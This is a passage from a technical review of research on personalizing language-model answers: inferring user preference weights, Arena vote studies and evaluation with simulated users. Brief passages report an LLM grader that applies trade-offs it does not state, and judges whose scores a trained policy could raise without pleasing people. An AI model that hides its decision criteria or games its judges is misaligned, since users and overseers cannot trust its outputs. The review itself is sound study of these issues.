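*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) combines the two sources of information. Its system chooses among six tutoring styles, such as rigorous proofs or guiding questions. A separate model first scores how well each style suits the question. The system then learns how much each student likes each style regardless of the question, and how closely the student's choices follow the suitability scores. It also uses earlier students' sessions to set its prior for new students.

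Puech and colleagues measured how far the two displayed answers fell short of a simulated student's favorite, excluding the gap that is unavoidable when a system must show two different styles. Over sessions of 24 questions, their system reduced the remaining gap by 44% to 48% compared with showing random pairs. When two of the researchers judged what the described students would prefer, they agreed with each other 69.6% of the time and with the simulation slightly more often.

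### Keeping a range of preference weights

A system doesn't have to settle on one estimate. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, keep every set of preference weights that the available information allows, and pick a winner only if all of them agree. For a set $\mathcal{W}$ of admissible weights, they calculate the lowest and highest possible weighted difference between two responses:

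$$\Big[\min_{\mathbf w\in\mathcal W}\mathbf w^\top\Delta,\;\; \max_{\mathbf w\in\mathcal W}\mathbf w^\top\Delta\Big].$$

In the earlier example, the responses differ by +2 on helpfulness and −1 on brevity, so the weighted difference ranges from −0.4 to 1.4 as the helpfulness weight goes from 0.2 to 0.8. Some admissible weights favor each response, so the rule selects neither. If the helpfulness weight is at least 0.4, the range narrows to 0.2 to 1.4, and the rule selects the first response.

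Pan and colleagues developed this rule for language models that grade responses against a rubric, because such graders often apply an unstated trade-off when the rubric doesn't give one. When neither response was better on every criterion and the rubric gave no priorities, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 176 of 400 cases. In 119 of those 176 cases, its output didn't include the trade-off it had used.

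A user's choices can narrow the range of possible weights. Picking the first response in the example implies a helpfulness weight above one third, if the choice contains no error. Pan and colleagues tested this on 80 people who had compared responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, using up to four earlier choices from each person, all between responses with competing strengths. For two people, no set of weights could explain the choices. For the rest, the narrower ranges allowed 110 more decisions among 4,847 new comparisons. When the person had a clear preference, these added decisions were wrong 15.1% of the time, compared with 0.7% for decisions where one response was at least as good on every quality. Using up to eight choices gave slightly worse results, because no set of weights could now explain the choices of four people and the rule made fewer new decisions.

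The errors show the drawback of treating choices as certain. A careless answer can permanently exclude a person's true weights, whereas the Bradley–Terry update only makes them less likely. A chatbot can't decline to answer its user either, but when a comparison is undecided, it can show both responses and ask which one the user prefers.

### When the inferred preference weights are wrong or have no effect

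People often answer the same question differently the second time. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, respondents who saw the same question twice gave the same answer 57.9% of the time. That survey was about unfamiliar health services, and people may be more consistent about writing style. Repeating a few comparisons would let a developer estimate the consistency $c$ instead of assuming it.

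People can also disagree about the scores themselves. Pan and colleagues applied a rule that picks a response only if it is better on some quality and worse on none. The rule contradicted a person's overall preference 0.6% of the time when it used that person's own ratings of the qualities, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average ratings of three other people. A system that scores responses with a shared reward model has the same problem. If the reward model gives an answer a high helpfulness score but the user finds it unhelpful, the system may infer that the user doesn't care about helpfulness.

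Users' preferences can also change, and a long history of choices then makes the estimate slower to adjust. Suppose the user in the two-value example picks the more helpful response ten times, which puts the odds of a 0.8 weight at about 1,000 to 1. If the user then starts to prefer brevity, they must choose the shorter response seven times in a row before 0.2 becomes the more likely value. Puech and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed within a session, and VRF leaves changing preferences to future work. Giving older choices less influence would speed up the adjustment but leave less data for each estimate. Users could also correct the inferences directly, as Wojtowicz and colleagues let them do. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) avoids old data by finding the preferred response to each question separately, but the user has to make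 new comparisons every time.

If the policy doesn't follow the preference weights, even correct weights have no effect, and inferring them from choices can go wrong. Suppose a system generates one response at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and another at 0.2, but the policy writes nearly the same text for both. The user's choice is then nearly random, but a system that uses only the requested weights will treat it as evidence of the user's preferences. Scoring the actual responses avoids this mistake because their scores are nearly equal, so the choice barely changes the estimate.

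The inferred weights must also apply to the same dimensions the policy was trained on. PReF's coefficients apply to base rewards that nobody named in advance, so a policy trained on weights for helpfulness and harmlessness can't use them. Shenfeld and colleagues instead use the personal reward to guide generation or to choose among several finished answers. To test the inference and the policy together, a developer could have users compare answers generated with their own inferred weights against answers generated with another user's, without telling them which is which.

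## Whether a few dimensions cover what users want

Inferring someone's preference weights helps only if a short list of dimensions can describe what that person wants. A developer who offers controls for a few qualities relies on four assumptions:

1. The list includes the qualities that people care about.
2. Each person's taste is a stable weighting of those qualities.
3. The policy can produce the answer that this weighting favors.
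4. The person likes an answer better when its weighted score is higher.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, if the hunter mainly wants a link to the official season dates, they can't request one by adjusting the settings for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Twenty-one reasons for choosing an answer

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, 2025) looked for a short list of reasons behind 18,319 votes on the chatbot comparison site Arena. They showed GPT-4o each question, both answers and the winner, and asked for the most likely reasons for the choice. GPT-4o gave 4,469 distinct reasons and grouped them into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the votes. Clarity was a reason in 48% of the votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29%, and conciseness and relevance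 in 15% each.

The 21 categories cover more than 89% of the distinct reasons in GPT-4o's explanations. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe this as 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals, but their analysis treats every vote separately and doesn't compare individuals.

They then showed 50 people 20 pairs each and asked why somebody else had preferred the winning answer. The options were "other" and five reasons, one of which GPT-4o had written for that pair, while the other four came from more loosely related votes. People chose "other" 8.35% of the time, from which the researchers conclude that the categories cover over 90% of real human preferences. That conclusion is too strong, because the raters were guessing at a stranger's motives and the options usually included a plausible explanation tailored to the pair.

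Explaining a choice is also much easier than predicting it. If the hunter picks the plain list of animals, "conciseness" explains the choice, and "thoroughness" would explain picking the list with legal advice equally well. A set of qualities that includes both can account for either choice, so nobody needs "other", but it doesn't predict what the hunter will pick next. To predict that, a developer has to know in advance how much each quality matters to this person for this question.

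The categories also change meaning with the topic. In programming questions, "conciseness" often refers to compact code, while elsewhere it usually means a short reply, so a single conciseness control might not work for both.

### How well a short list predicts choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, tested prediction directly on seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes the difference between two answers with a few of 32 learned features. A language model then gave the features names such as "uses emojis".

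With an average of four active features per pair, the predictions scored 0.672 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model that read the full text scored 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of its improvement over chance. In a similar analysis of six datasets, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* attributes much of the predictable signal to 5 to 10 concepts. Both results describe the pooled choices of many people, so they support a short list of features for the average user more than for any one person.

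Annotators in one dataset wrote down the reasons for their choices. An AI judge matched 60.4% of these reasons to at least one of the pair's four active features, and 33.3% to at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. This is a better check than the "other" rate because the reasons came from the people who made the choices.

A list can also omit a quality because the answers in the data never differed on it. Annotators for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instructions for starting conversations. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model told to express diverse values, and differed in content, such as whether they emphasized sustainability. A developer who studied only PRISM could easily conclude that users don't care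 about sustainability.

### Why 6% of the variation might be enough

The 15 dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues discovered for language model responses captured only 6% of the variation between the responses' embeddings. This is weak evidence against a short list being enough, because embeddings also reflect the topic. The researchers measured variation between responses drawn at random from the whole collection, so much of it presumably comes from differences in what the questions were about, which don't affect a user's choice between two answers to the same question.

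Suppose embeddings vary in only two independent directions, topic with a variance of 99 and tone with a variance of 1. Topic then accounts for 99% of the variation in the embeddings and tone for 1%. But for a person who cares only about tone, the tone dimension captures all of the variation in how much they like an answer, and the topic dimension captures none.

Similarly, in the movie experiment, the ten named dimensions captured 14.6% of the variation between movies, and the best possible ten directions would have captured about 31%, yet both sets predicted people's real choices about equally well. The 6% figure is therefore weak evidence against a short list. Only people's choices between responses could show whether those 15 dimensions are enough.

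### The Arena study: how much tastes differ

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how users differ. The study uses 128,317 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, covering 105 models. It measures thirteen features of each response: length, ordered and unordered lists, headers, bold text, tables, emoji, links, reading ease, positive and negative tone, and assertive and tentative hedging. An AI judge also scored factual accuracy from 0 to 10.

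In simplified form, their choice model gives a response from model $m$ the value

$$V = \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \delta_m - a\,L(s).$$

Here $x_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ in the response, $\beta_k$ is the user's taste for it, and $\delta_m$ is the model's general appeal. $L(s)$ is the loss from having an accuracy score of $s$ instead of 10, and $a$ is how much the user minds inaccuracy. Unless the user rejects both responses, the choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, with $V$ as the score. The tastes vary with the user and the kind of prompt.

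Accuracy had the largest effect, mainly at low scores. With everything else equal, the average user has a 73% chance of picking a response that scores 7 for accuracy over one that scores 3, but only a 57% chance of picking a perfect response over one that scores 7. The estimates imply that 16% of users put no weight on judged accuracy, though part of this may reflect the judge's errors. The data fit equally well if 10% of users slightly prefer less accurate answers.

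Users differ in both the direction and the strength of many style preferences. The table gives tastes in logits, the units of $V$. For length, each value is the taste for an increase of one standard deviation.

| Feature | Average taste | Standard deviation across users | Users who dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link | −0.06 | 1.5 | about 52% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |
| A table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |
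| More length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |

Links barely matter to the average user, so a reward model trained on everybody's votes would learn almost no preference for or against them. But a user whose taste for links is one standard deviation above average would pick a response with a link over an otherwise identical one 81% of the time, compared with 17% for a user one standard deviation below average.

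Neither HelpSteer nor UltraFeedback has a dimension for links, emoji or tables, so a developer who takes reward dimensions from them leaves out the style features that Arena's users disagree on most.

### The Arena study: predicted gains from personalization

Fradkin and colleagues then used the choice model to simulate services that adapt to their users. They drew 1,000 simulated users from the estimated range of tastes and collected answers from ten language models to 4,916 prompts. The baseline service always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average value. The table shows how often a simulated user would prefer each service's answer to the baseline's.

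| What the service does | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Picks from ten models' answers, using the prompt | 54% |
| Picks from ten models' answers, using the prompt and the user's tastes | 65% |
| Picks from ten Gemini answers, using the prompt and the user's tastes | 61% |
| Writes the user's tastes into Gemini's prompt | 68% |
| Picks from six models' answers, with and without the tastes in the prompt | 77% |

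The last two rows cover a subset of 100 prompts and 100 simulated users. Picking from ten models with known preferences won 65% of the time on that subset too, so a few sentences in the prompt did about as well.

When the service picked from ten models, knowing the user's tastes accounted for 69% of the average gain in $V$. The third row shows that much of this gain requires only several answers to choose from, not different models.

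To steer the answers, the researchers turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four instructions, such as "Do not use any emojis." Answers written with these instructions gained 1.1 logits over fresh answers without them when scored by the intended user's tastes. The average gain was slightly below zero when they were scored by another user's tastes, so the instructions tailored the answers to the user rather than improving them for everyone.

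Links account for 42% of that gain. The choice model gives a link the same value whether or not it works, and some of the links Gemini added may not have worked. If links were worth nothing, steering would win 61% of the time instead of 68%.

No person judged the steered answers. The same estimated tastes determined both the instructions and the scores, much as some earlier methods trained and tested with the same reward models. The 68% therefore shows that Gemini can adjust links, emoji, tables and length on request, and that users would like the result if the choice model estimates their tastes correctly. Fradkin and colleagues also note that the latest models are much better than those in their sample, so the exact gains may already be out of date.

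They also simulated learning a user's tastes from choices between two answers. Ten choices closed 29% of the gap between using the prompt alone and knowing the user's tastes completely. Forty choices closed 58% and raised the win rate to 60%. When the service used the learned tastes to write instructions for Gemini, ten choices gave about a third of the possible gain and forty gave 63%.

### Whether a person's taste stays the same

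All these simulations assume that a user's tastes don't change from one prompt to the next. Arena links only some votes to the same person, mostly within one sitting, and the choice model doesn't use those links. Suppose half of all votes favor tables. Half the users might always like them, or every user might like them half the time, perhaps when comparing products. The votes would look the same, but a profile would be very useful in the first case and useless in the second. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. If tastes do change, the real gains from a fixed profile would be smaller than the simulated ones.

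*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compared these rankings with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 using Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 using Elo ratings, another way of turning wins and losses into a ranking. This large difference suggests that the individual rankings are noisy, probably because each person's votes are spread over many models.

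In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, or 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The overall rate is what we would expect if each person had a fixed favorite in every pair and picked it 80% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$). If so, even perfect knowledge of someone's taste would predict only about 80% of their choices. This is a rough estimate because the sample is small.

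Preferences can also reverse with the setting. Movva and colleagues found that informal language raised a response's win rate by 7 percentage points on Reddit, while annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked it. Refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points on Arena, whereas complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. Each dataset involved different people, but the same person might also enjoy a joke on Reddit and dislike one in an answer about taxes.

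### Preferences that conflict within one person

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, make this kind of change their subject. (They are not the group behind Directional Preference Alignment or the one behind HelpSteer.) They argue that one person's preferences can shift with the task or mood, so that someone who is cautious in one situation takes risks in another. They represent a person's current preference as

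$$p(z) = BUz,$$

where $z$ is a short list of numbers that describes the person's present state, and the matrices $U$ and $B$ turn it into a full description of preferences. As the person's state changes, $z$ moves but doesn't get longer. Changing tastes therefore don't necessarily require more dimensions, but the system does have to notice when to move. Wang and colleagues assume this low-dimensional structure and don't measure it in people.

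A single average can't represent preferences that vary by topic. If a user wants short answers except about medication, averaging a brevity weight of 0.9 with one of 0.1 may produce medium-length answers to everything. A separate setting for each topic would solve the problem without adding dimensions.

Wang and colleagues built a dataset of dilemmas around four pairs of opposed preferences: taking or avoiding risks, competing or collaborating, immediate or delayed rewards, and intuitive or analytical decisions. Their method, preference-paired fine-tuning (PFT), trains a model on both sides of the same dilemma at once:

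$$\lambda_+\,\ell(x,p^+,y^+) + \lambda_-\,\ell(x,p^-,y^-).$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $x$ is the dilemma, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the responses that suit the opposed preferences $p^+$ and $p^-$. As in MO-ODPO, the prompt states which preference applies.

On multiple-choice questions, a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on one side of each pair answered 85% correctly for that side and 35% for the other. With PFT, the scores were 88% and 82%. Ordinary fine-tuning on both sides gave 85% and 74%, so most of the improvement came from including both preferences in the data. With an 8-billion-parameter model, PFT averaged 88.9% and ordinary fine-tuning on both sides averaged 86.6%.

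The researchers also let the model infer a user's preference from three past choices. According to the abstract, using limited user history gave a 44.76% improvement over models trained on one preference. In the results, however, 44.76% is the smaller model's accuracy when it had to select every suitable option, so the improvement figure may be a mistake.

These experiments test whether a model can act on either of two opposed preferences. They don't follow people over time, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work. The paper's evidence that people's preferences change comes from earlier psychology studies. Wang and colleagues also say that their preference pairs don't capture the full complexity of human values.

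### Whether the model can produce the preferred answer

Many policies in earlier sections barely respond to their settings or also change other qualities. A quality can also explain people's choices without being easy to steer. Vodrahalli and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the votes for each category and found a significant improvement in only about 40% of cases, though training for conciseness cut response length by 60%. They suspect the training method is less suited to accuracy, and some categories had few examples.

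Random variation between answers also limits control. Fradkin and colleagues had nine models answer 497 prompts five times each. For the average user, the value of repeated answers from the same model to the same prompt varied with a standard deviation of 0.56 logits, about as much as how well different models suit a particular prompt (0.54). A user may therefore find that one answer suits them and the next doesn't, even with identical settings. A service can generate several answers and choose the best, but it must pay for all of them and needs a reliable way to choose.

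### Whether people prefer the answer with the higher score

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, the same model wrote both answers, but only one had access to nine facts about the person. When the model was told to use these facts where appropriate, people preferred the personalized answer 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9% of the time, and were otherwise indifferent. When it was encouraged to use them whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs with large differences, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

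Automatic judges favored personalized answers much more than people did. When people had a clear preference between two answers, they chose the personalized one 45% of the time. A reward model given the personal facts chose it 81% of the time. A GPT-5.2 judge agreed with people on 58.1% of the pairs, barely better than the 55% it would have reached by always choosing the answer without personal facts. A developer who trains a policy against such judges could raise its score while producing answers that people like less.

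A short list of features predicted preferences much better when the features' weights were fitted to people's choices. In the same study, a language model proposed about a dozen features, and a regression fitted their weights to the choices of other participants. This predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences, compared with 59.6% when GPT-5.2 weighed the proposed features itself. The regression used the same weights for everyone, so it learned what people tend to like in common, which doesn't require a steerable policy. Its two largest weights were for additional headings and greater length.

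### How rarely people choose their own settings

Fradkin and colleagues scored their policies with estimated tastes, and Wang and colleagues mostly relied on labeled options and GPT-4o's ratings. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which merges models to suit different users, uses simulated personas as judges. Rewording the persona descriptions left five of six results intact. In the sixth, the share of judgments that changed when the two answers were swapped rose from 49.4% to 73.4%. The paper notes that its findings remain untested on a wider range of human users.

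Even studies with real participants seldom let them adjust anything. Volunteers who tested UC-MOA and PReF only chose between answers. The twelve people in Zhang and colleagues' study moved sliders, but mainly to reproduce texts the researchers had chosen. None of these studies had people choose settings for their own questions and then compare the results with the model's default answers in a blind test.
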